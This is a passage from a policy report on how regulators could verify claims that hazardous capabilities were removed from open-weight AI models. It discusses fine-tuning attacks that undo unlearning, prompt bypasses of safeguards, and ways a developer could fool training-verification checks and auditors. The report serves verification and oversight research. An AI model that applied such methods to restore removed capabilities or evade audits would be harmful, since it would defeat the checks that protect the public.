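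The problem hardly affects a claim about recovery cost. Unlike deletion, recovery cost depends on the model's current weights rather than its history. If one company honestly deleted its hazardous papers and another forged its log but reached identical weights, an attacker would need the same effort to restore the hazardous knowledge in either model. A checker who can fine-tune Larkfield-2 can therefore measure its recovery cost without knowing how the company trained the model.

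Training history also matters when the checker compares Larkfield-2 with a twin that was never trained on the hazardous material. If Larkfield supplies the twin, it could cheat by including some hazardous papers in the twin's training data. The twin would then learn the rest with less training, and restoring the material to Larkfield-2 would look no easier than teaching it to a model that had never been trained on it. The checker would need evidence of what went into the twin, or would have to train one itself.

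### What proofs of training could add

A government could in principle check a developer's account by retraining the model, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that doing this routinely would take as much computing as all the developers use together. They propose a test that needs less. A model briefly fits the examples it has just seen better than other examples, so a checker with the data, the code and the weights saved during training can see whether each stretch of training had this effect. The checks can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computing used for training, but they will almost certainly miss a change to a few examples.

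*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the developer produces a tamper-evident record during training, with a fingerprint of the weights and data at every update. The system replays a random sample of updates to check whether they match the record. This slowed training by at most 19 percent on a model with two billion weights. In the paper's tests, replaying 1 percent of updates caught nearly all data tampering on the scale that other researchers have found effective for poisoning a model.

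Hiding dangerous knowledge may take fewer updates than that. If the system replays one update in a hundred, a developer who cheats in 300 updates gets caught about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but one who cheats in ten gets caught only about 10 percent of the time. In a large training run, a single update can cover millions of words, so ten could include thousands of papers. The authority could demand more replays, but that would take more computing. Liu and Sharma also say that a verifier using their method needs the training data to catch a developer who falsely claims to have withheld a text. And the record has to be made during training, so it is too late to make one for a finished model like Larkfield-2.

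Cryptographers are working on proofs that don't reveal the developer's secrets. *zkUnlearner* (2025) offers a way to prove that a company carried out unlearning and defends against two known kinds of forgery. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the developer first locks in the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how the locked model scores on them without revealing the model. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof took 131 seconds for the operations it covered. These proofs are more useful for closed models than for models whose weights will soon be public, but locking the weights before choosing the test is sensible in any audit.

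Even a perfect proof of training would not establish that the knowledge was gone. It could show that Larkfield ran RMU exactly as described, but fine-tuning undoes RMU. For a filtered model, it could show that certain papers were absent from the training data, but the model might have learned the same material from other sources. Thudi and colleagues add that a company could run a genuine, verified computation on a forged batch, so a checker would also need to control where the data comes from.

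### Who has tested open models so far

Government institutes are the obvious candidates for this work because they don't depend on developers' fees and can more easily arrange to handle material that nobody should publish. In the United States, the institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025 and assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, in July 2026.

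According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it had what it needed to fine-tune the model, but it tested the safeguards only with prompts. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used published methods for getting around refusals. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working software exploit, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

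CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 did not involve a removal claim. CAISI did not test a version with the built-in safeguards taken out, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Its biology test measured how often the model complied and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how much hazardous biology knowledge the model contains.

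Britain's AISI has come closer to testing removal. It supplied the secret prompt attack for the 2025 study by Che and colleagues, but they tested research models that no company was waiting to release. In 2026 AISI also published work on data filtering in open biology models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. That estimate is useful for assessing marginal risk, but not for checking whether removal works.

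University researchers have also tested removal independently, usually on models that were already public. This work includes the attacks on TAR and the estimated cost of undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues conclude from such work that filtering can give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it removes only a niche topic.

The review of gpt-oss by METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang is probably the closest thing to an independent pre-release audit of a filtered model. But OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself, and it didn't rely on the filtering to justify the release. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release.

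### Obstacles to a reliable check

To measure how hard it is to restore a removed capability, a checker needs the texts that an attacker would use, and if the capability returns, the checker has made a dangerous model. The checker therefore needs secure computers, vetted staff and a rule for destroying what it makes. Charnock and colleagues warn that the training sets and successful attack strategies could help criminals if they leaked. Testing on Larkfield's servers would keep the restored model in one place, but Larkfield might then see the test material and train its next model to resist it. One compromise is to test first with harmless stand-ins and use the real material only on models that pass. Most unlearned models would probably fail the first stage.

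Another problem is that auditors have a reason to favour a developer that chooses and pays them. Suppose a false claim has a 20 percent chance of getting past any one auditor, and Larkfield can quietly try five and submit the best report. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. It also recommends that auditors set their own criteria instead of confirming the company's, and urges work on other ways to pay them. The simplest would be for Larkfield to pay the authority, which would then pick the auditor.

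Auditors also get little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with each of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and say that three weeks or less is usually too short to design new methods or rerun failed tests. Larkfield's own engineers had two weeks, so an outsider with one week would probably learn less than the company already knows.

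With a longer window, the developer may keep changing the model while the outsiders work. For open weights, the authority can easily fix this by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the file the auditor tested. Anyone can then check the file Larkfield publishes against that fingerprint.

The last obstacle is secrecy. Non-disclosure agreements protect hazardous details and trade secrets, but they can also hide a bad result. Sometimes outsiders get only an assurance, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An auditor of Larkfield-2 could keep the attack recipe and training texts secret while publishing the level of access, the time spent, the number of methods tried and the lowest recovery cost found. Without at least the level of access, readers can't tell whether "no capability found" means the auditor fine-tuned the model for a month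 or only questioned it for an afternoon.

### Testing after publication, and before it

Defenders of open release can reply that publication is the best audit, because anyone can then attack the weights by any method, for as long as they like, without signing an agreement, and no appointed auditor could match the variety of people who will try. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier, and CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2.

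If people find a failure after a model is published, it is too late to fix that model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST (2026) published its summary of CAISI's findings on 17 July. If CAISI had found a cheap way to unlock a weapons capability, people would already have had a month to download the model. Researchers would also face an awkward choice about what to publish, because a detailed warning would teach attackers the method and waiting would not bring a fix.

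Staged access is meant to allow some of this outside testing while the developer can still decide against releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe several forms. A developer can admit a limited group of users, let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, or give users most of the layers and withhold the rest, although attackers can often reconstruct the withheld part if it is small. Encryption can let people use a model without seeing its weights, but it works only for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a leading system has.

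For a removal claim, the fine-tuning service is the most useful of these, because it lets outsiders try to recover the removed capability. Larkfield could run one for six months, with a prize for anyone who restores the hazardous biology score. Outside teams are also less likely than Larkfield's engineers to share the same blind spots. If a cheap method exists and each team independently has a 5 percent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one team finds it is about 40 percent with ten teams and 92 percent with 50. The authority would have to see the results as they came in, since Larkfield would have an incentive to play down a successful recovery.

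The service has to accept hazardous training data, or it tests very little. Casper and colleagues expect a developer to leave such data unrestricted to see realistic misuse, and reason that malicious users would then have little incentive to disguise it. That seems too hopeful, because someone who wants a weapon and knows that the company is watching can wait for the weights to be released. Larkfield would also be letting people restore the capability on its own machines, so it would have to vet participants and control what they could take away.

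A hosted service also rules out some attacks, such as editing the weights directly, unless Larkfield builds in a way to run them. The authority could have these attacks tested by giving the weights to a few vetted teams during the same six months.

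## Whether any AI regulator has accepted a removal claim

As of 5 December 2026, no public record shows an AI regulator approving an open-weight release, or excusing one from a legal duty, because the developer claimed to have removed a dangerous capability. Nor does any show a regulator rejecting such a claim.

The main reason is that developers don't need permission to publish weights in the United States or the European Union, so OpenAI never needed an official's approval to release gpt-oss. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, the government bodies that know most about testing, can test a model and publish what they find, but neither can stop a release.

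The lack of approvals is therefore very weak evidence about whether removal claims are sound. If a licensing board had heard 20 claims and rejected them all, Larkfield should worry, but even a lenient board would have approved none if it had heard none. Neither Larkfield nor its opponents can cite a past decision.

The public record may also be incomplete. The White House reviews models under a framework it has not published, and Chinese officials can settle matters privately with a company. Officials in either country could have accepted a removal claim without outsiders learning of it.

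Several rules treat open-weight models leniently, but they do not show that a regulator has accepted a removal claim. The lenient treatment depends on whether the weights are public, so a model with all its weapons knowledge intact qualifies as easily as one without any.

### The closest case: Anthropic's Fable 5

The nearest thing to a counterexample involves closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. Those safeguards limited the model's help with certain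 cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "taken steps in close coordination with the US government to address the risks". Lutnick also said publicly that the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

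An official with real power accepted a developer's changes as a reason to let a model back on the market. The changes were extra safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and what The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* calls a set of security commitments. The department accepted these as better controls around a capability that the model still had.

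Because Fable 5 is closed, Anthropic can still repair its safeguards and the department can reimpose the licence requirement. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept evidence for Fable 5 that it would reject for Larkfield-2.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6, another closed model, went through a similar process. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says OpenAI limited the model's launch on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch it broadly. That decision didn't involve a removal claim either.

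The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these episodes amount to informal licensing. A company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's best models will not treat a request as optional. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". If they are right, the American government may have more power over an open release than its formal rules suggest. Before publication, the Commerce Department could try sending Larkfield a letter like the one Anthropic received. A letter sent after publication would be too late in practice, and also in law, because American export rules generally don't cover published information. There is no public record of the department trying this with the developer of an open-weight model.

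### Federal rules before 2026

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI contained some of the best American wording for judging a removal claim. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covered large models that showed a seriously dangerous capability "or could be easily modified to exhibit" one. Models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against misuse.

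Refusal training could not have taken a model out of that definition. Unlearning that an attacker can reverse for tens of dollars probably couldn't have either, because such a model is easily modified. A developer whose unlearning cost $2 million to reverse would have had a much better argument. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had settled what counted as "easily" modified.

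Even under that order, a removal claim would have gone into a report rather than an application. Companies had to tell the government about their safety tests and protective measures once a model's training passed 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The open biology model Evo 2 shows how low the second figure was. Its largest version has 40 billion weights and saw 9.3 trillion units of DNA. By the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per unit of data, training took

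6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

calculations, or 22 times the threshold. But Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after the order's revocation. The duty might not have applied anyway, since the order referred to companies and Evo 2's main developer, the Arc Institute, is a non-profit.

Biden's order also asked the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study models with widely available weights. The NTIA's July 2024 report recommended against restricting such weights for the time being, and advised the government to collect evidence about their risks and prepare to act if those risks grew. It evaluated the weights by their marginal risk. Under that approach, officials could have used evidence about removal to decide whether restrictions were necessary, but developers did not need to submit any because the weights were not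 restricted.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first American export rule to cover model weights specifically. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, but exempted published weights. The department reasoned that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks at the time.

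The exemption applied whether or not a model had safeguards. Suppose Larkfield had trained two identical models above the threshold. It then put one through unlearning and kept it closed, and published the other with its knowledge of pathogens intact. Larkfield could have needed a licence to send the unlearned model to a foreign customer, even though anyone abroad could have downloaded the published one.

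This exemption never had any practical effect. The department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the rule "has never been enforced". Its main provisions restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. These restrictions may affect who can train a powerful model, but they give officials no reason to examine what a developer has removed from one.

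### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up the current federal review. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), rules out using the relevant section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It covers the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models, so this limit also applies to open-weight models.

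Instead, the order told agencies to design a voluntary process. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using a classified benchmark. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack, and the order's instructions to agencies are mostly about defending computer systems. Larkfield's claim is about biology, so this process does not cover it.

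A company that claims to have removed offensive hacking ability from its model could present that claim when it asks whether the model is covered. If the NSA tests the model as submitted, successful suppression could lower the score enough to keep the model below the threshold. The government would then have relied on the behavioural claim, which is the least informative one for open weights. The agency could fine-tune the model before testing it, but the order doesn't require this, and outsiders can't check whether it does because the benchmark is secret.

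Officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) reported that day that open models were excluded, citing two sources familiar with the discussions. Axios' *Scoop*, also citing unnamed sources, reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It also reports that the framework contains a provision that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

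This exemption, too, is based on openness, not on a government finding that open models lack dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it seems to exempt the models that worry Washington most, the powerful open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

Some makers of open models are unhappy about the exclusion too. Nolan reports that they aren't sure whether they could submit a model, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Such a company might welcome an official check of its removal claim even if the law didn't require one.

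The exclusion may not last. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials said at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. The testing would still be voluntary and about cybersecurity, so it would not test a removal claim about biological weapons.

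What happened next is unclear. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished in September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models it covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent, but the basic complaint is hard to dispute. Other developers can't learn what evidence would satisfy the rules if only the government and a few companies can read them.

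### California, New York and Illinois

California came close to making release depend on something like a removal claim. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have forbidden developers to release any of the largest models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to explain how their testing dealt with changes that other people might make to a model after training. Larkfield's fine-tuning experiments would have been central evidence under such a law.

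SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later and which took effect in January 2026, has no such ban. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks and judge whether their mitigations are adequate before deployment. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement.

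Larkfield could put its removal claim in those documents. No official would approve the claim before release, but the company would be taking a legal risk if it exaggerated. SB 53 forbids a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", with a defence for good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

In early 2024, a company that had seen RMU's test scores might reasonably have said that it had removed a capability. That claim is much harder to defend in December 2026, because fine-tuning has so often undone such methods since. Larkfield would be safer stating only which attacks its engineers tried and what resources those attacks required. The law therefore gives the company some reason to make the more informative claim, even though nobody checks it in advance.

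The financial incentive is modest. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

SB 53 also leaves a gap in the reporting of failures. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but its definition covers unauthorised changes to weights only if they result in death or injury, and an open licence normally authorises people to change the weights. If a student restored Larkfield-2's capability and posted the result, Larkfield probably wouldn't have to report it until someone was harmed.

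From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version that legislators first passed in June 2025 was less like California's law and would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Publishing a removal claim in a safety framework would not give Larkfield official approval.

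*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. If a developer's safety framework relied on unlearning, an auditor might ask to see the evidence. But an annual audit of a company is not a test of each model before release, and the auditor could easily arrive months after the weights were published.

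### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a narrow exemption for open-source models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and supply information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 lifts these two duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The developer still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data.

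That summary could help slightly in checking a claim about data filtering. Under the European Commission's template, developers name the main datasets and list the internet domains that supplied the most text. A reader might learn that Larkfield collected material from a virology archive, but not which papers its filter removed.

The exemption does not apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model may belong in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, even if they release the weights under an open licence.

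Article 52 of the EU AI Act lets a developer present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "due to its specific characteristics", does not pose systemic risks despite meeting the technical condition. The Commission can accept or reject the argument. This is probably the provision in current Western law that comes closest to letting a regulator grant an exemption based on a removal claim, but no published decision shows the Commission granting one on that basis.

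Larkfield would have trouble using it because the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Even if unlearning had removed all of Larkfield-2's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, the model could still write software, plan and persuade as well as the leading systems. A claim about biological weapons also addresses only part of the first of four risks that developers must always consider under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation.

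Open biology models mostly fall outside these rules because the Commission's guidelines normally count a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Evo 2 generates DNA sequences, and its estimated training computation was less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ threshold, so its developers had no reason to ask the Commission to accept their data filtering.

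For a model like Larkfield-2, the code of practice is more useful than the exemption. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking". Signatories must also take account of how they plan to release the model. Together, these provisions mean that unlearning in an open model has to withstand fine-tuning, so a low score on hazardous biology is not enough. However, the code sets no minimum recovery cost.

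Signatories must also give the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model before they put it on the market. The report has to justify the decision to go ahead, describe the safety margins and identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Under those conditions, Larkfield could state how far the cost of recovery might fall before its claim failed. The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's approval.

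Signatories must normally also bring in qualified independent evaluators. One exception is for a model that is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process. A developer could try to qualify for this exception by claiming that unlearning had made its new model no more dangerous than an older one. If the Commission accepted a low test score as proof, the removal claim would help the developer avoid the outside testing most likely to disprove it.

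The code is voluntary. Meta, long one of the main American publishers of open weights, refused to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements, but can propose its own way of doing so.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can also require mitigations, restrict a model's availability, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €2 billion in turnover the maximum is €60 million, a much stronger incentive to be careful than California's penalty.

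A recall can't retrieve published weights, so the Commission has to act before an open release. The Act gives it a chance to do so by requiring developers to notify it within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that they will cross it, which can be months before release. The Commission could use that time to question a removal claim, but the developer doesn't need a licence to release the model.

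The rules also put little responsibility on someone who restores a removed capability. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The attacks that have undone unlearning used a tiny fraction of that. The AI Act's safety duties for general-purpose models therefore probably would not apply to the attacker, though criminal law may.

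In July 2025, the month the code came out, *Beyond the Binary* judged that existing governance frameworks were not equipped for open weights. The code's language on fine-tuning answers part of that criticism. Whether the rest is answered depends on how the Commission uses its new powers, which it has had for only four months.

### China

China's government has more practical control over releases than the American or European authorities, but it has not publicly used that control to judge a removal claim. Its main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, covers services offered to the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The regulation exempts organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public, so publishing weights does not by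 itself clearly trigger these duties. DeepSeek's release policy similarly separates publishing weights from offering a public service.

Chinese standards do cover training-data filtering in some detail. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, a provider should not use a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. Reviewers must also check by hand at least 4,000 items chosen at random from the whole training set, and at least 96 percent of them must pass.

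These figures suit the document's main purpose, which is to limit politically forbidden, discriminatory and otherwise unlawful content. They are much too loose to support a claim that a model never learned how to make a weapon. Suppose that 1,000 hazardous papers remain in a training set of 100 million documents. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 includes even one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

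or about 4 percent. And if the reviewers did find one, the training set could still pass easily, because the standard tolerates 160 bad items in the sample.

A separate document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024, calls for the "exclusion of sensitive data in high-risk fields", including nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This is about as clear an endorsement of data filtering as any major government has given. But the framework is guidance, and it recommends filtering as good practice for developers in general. It does not make filtering grounds for publishing a model's weights, or set a test for whether the filtering worked.

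Chinese companies have continued to publish powerful models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and infers that officials did not consider open distribution of these models an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable, but officials could have reached that view without believing that anyone had removed a dangerous capability. They may have thought the models were too weak to be dangerous, or that the benefits outweighed the risk.

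Webster describes several benefits of open releases that might weigh heavily, none of which depends on unlearning. The releases have put Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring business to Chinese cloud companies. They also help start-ups attract investors and staff, and put pressure on American competitors' prices.

In a July 2026 speech that supports either course, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", but also to "ensure security and controllability". Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, since people in China already communicate under heavy surveillance and the best models need expensive hardware. A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems a more plausible trigger.

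The policy could change. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. If the restrictions allowed exports under licence, a Chinese developer would have a strong reason to argue that its model no longer contained whatever worried the authorities. Officials would then have to decide what evidence to accept. Webster thinks cyber capabilities are the most likely to worry them. Those capabilities are among the hardest to remove cleanly.

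## How regulators in other fields judge claims that a danger was removed

AI regulators have no precedents for judging Larkfield's claim, but regulators in other fields judge similar claims. American biosecurity officials decide whether scientists have weakened a germ enough to exempt it from special controls. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether an opioid painkiller's label may describe the drug as resistant to abuse. European data protection authorities decide whether anyone could still extract personal data from an AI model trained on it.

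### Weakened pathogens

The US Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold, use or transfer the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Many scientists prefer to work with weakened strains, which are safer and sometimes serve as vaccines. The regulation, eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*, allows the health secretary to exclude a weakened strain that "does not pose a severe threat to public health and safety". According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a weakened strain is excluded only if the programme has assessed it, so a laboratory can't declare its own strain safe.

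Regulators treat killed pathogens more leniently than weakened ones. A laboratory doesn't have to apply if it has killed the pathogen by a validated method and tests confirm that nothing viable is left. The difference between killing and weakening a pathogen is close to the difference between removing a model's capability and suppressing it, since a weakened germ still has most of what made the original dangerous. The laboratory may validate its method on a similar strain, but if some strains resist the method better than others, it must test the more resistant ones too. An AI authority could apply the same rule to a developer that tests unlearning on a small model and then wants to publish a large one.

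The Federal Select Agent Program's *Exclusion Guidance Document* sets out what an application for a weakened strain should contain. The application should identify the genetic changes that weaken the strain, show a measured drop in virulence in suitable animals, and document any history of the strain not causing disease. It should also show how rarely the strain reverts by itself and how hard it would be to engineer the virulence back. For an open-weight model, the strain reverting by itself corresponds to a hospital accidentally weakening the safeguards while fine-tuning, and engineering the virulence back corresponds to an attacker deliberately removing them.

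The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helps run the programme. *Review of Requests to Exclude Attenuated Strains of Select Agents*, by Smith, Gangadharam and colleagues at the CDC, describes how applicants compare the weakened strain with a harmless relative from the same genus. If the strain is no more dangerous than the relative, there is little reason to control it. Larkfield's comparison with a twin that never learned the hazardous material would serve the same purpose.

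A committee of federal scientists from the health, agriculture, homeland security and defence departments assesses the evidence for human pathogens. It can recommend approval, refusal or a delay while the applicant supplies more data. If the programme refuses an application, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and the programme must then give its reasons in writing.

Between 2003 and 2017 the programme received 79 requests and approved 60 of them, or 76 percent. The most common reason for refusal was insufficient data on how far the applicant had weakened the strain or toxin. Officials can therefore demand real evidence and still approve most applications. But 13 of the approvals, all in 2017, were for strains with the same genetic change, so the 60 approvals were not all separate judgements. Laboratories also have little reason to apply when they know their evidence is poor, so the approval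 rate doesn't show how many AI developers would succeed.

An exclusion is permanent unless someone restores or enhances the strain's virulence, in which case the resulting strain is regulated again. This happened with a vaccine against Junín virus, which causes Argentine haemorrhagic fever. CDC's *Select Agent* (2024) says the agency excluded the vaccine strain in February 2003, citing its safe use among farm workers in Argentina. In a study published on 20 March 2024, scientists restored the strain's virulence. The committee reviewed the data, and on 3 May, 44 days later, CDC determined that the restored versions were select agents. The vaccine strain itself is still exempt, but a laboratory that makes a restored version needs permission to keep it.

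Even a strain that nobody has restored can be dangerous in circumstances that the evidence did not cover. In 2009 a researcher in Chicago died after infection with an excluded strain of the plague bacterium. Investigators tested whether the strain had regained its virulence, but it killed fewer than 3 percent of the mice they injected. CDC's *Fatal Laboratory-Acquired Infection with an Attenuated Yersinia pestis Strain* suggests that the man's undiagnosed hereditary iron overload may have made up for the strain's weakness. Pasting a missing document into Larkfield-2's prompt could similarly make up for what the model lacks.

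The Federal Select Agent Program has kept that type of plague strain on its *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* list. One death in unusual circumstances, after years of use in many laboratories, is arguably weak grounds for controlling the strain again.

### Opioids that resist tampering

People who abuse opioid painkillers often crush or dissolve the tablets to snort or inject the drug. Manufacturers have responded with tablets that are harder to crush or dissolve. FDA's nonbinding guidance *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) explains what evidence a company should provide before labeling such a product abuse-deterrent.

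An opioid qualifies for FDA's abuse-deterrent label if its properties "meaningfully deter abuse, even if they do not fully prevent abuse". FDA does not set a numerical threshold because it expects the products to improve. It compares each new product with those already on the market, and may deny the label to one whose deterrent is easier to defeat than that of an approved abuse-deterrent version of the same opioid.

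The company normally does three kinds of study before the product goes on sale. In the laboratory, its staff try to defeat the tablet's protection against tampering, using both simple and more sophisticated methods until one works, and record how much effort it took. They then measure how quickly the drug enters the body after tampering. Finally, volunteers with experience of opioids take the tampered product and an ordinary opioid on separate occasions and rate how much they like each from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

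FDA recommends calculating each volunteer's reduction in liking as

reduction = (*c* − *t*) / (*c* − 50) × 100 percent

where *c* is the highest rating for the ordinary opioid and *t* the highest for the new product. If a volunteer gives them 90 and 70, the reduction is 20/40, or 50 percent. An earlier formula used the volunteer's rating of a placebo in place of 50. A volunteer who rated the placebo at 70 would then have shown a reduction of 20/20, or 100 percent, with no change in the ratings of the two drugs. FDA rejects that formula because it rewards a product for being tested on people who like placebos. It also wants the company to settle in advance how large a reduction counts as a success. An authority reading Larkfield's scores would need to check the same two things, the baseline and when the company chose its target.

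The company runs the studies and FDA reviews the results. FDA also requires every company with an abuse-deterrent label to study the product after it goes on sale, because the agency has limited data on whether laboratory results predict less abuse. These later studies should cover addiction, overdose and death as well as tampering. They need comparison drugs so that researchers don't attribute to the tablet a fall in abuse that has another cause. If people learn to defeat the technology, FDA may require the company to revise the label.

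OxyContin is the best-known case. Purdue Pharma's original tablet released a large dose of oxycodone over about 12 hours, and people who crushed it could get the whole dose at once. FDA's advisers discussed laboratory tampering tests at meetings about OxyContin in 2008 and 2009. The agency approved a version that was harder to crush in April 2010, and Purdue switched to it that August. FDA did not allow the label to describe the new tablet's abuse-deterrent properties until April 2013, almost three years after Purdue began selling it. That month, FDA also announced that it would not approve generic copies of the original, which kept the easily crushed version from returning to the market.

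Snorting and injection of OxyContin later fell. Most of the outside advisers who reviewed the studies for FDA in September 2020 accepted that the new tablet had contributed, but they did not find convincing evidence that it had reduced overdoses. One likely reason is that the design did nothing to stop people from swallowing the tablets whole.

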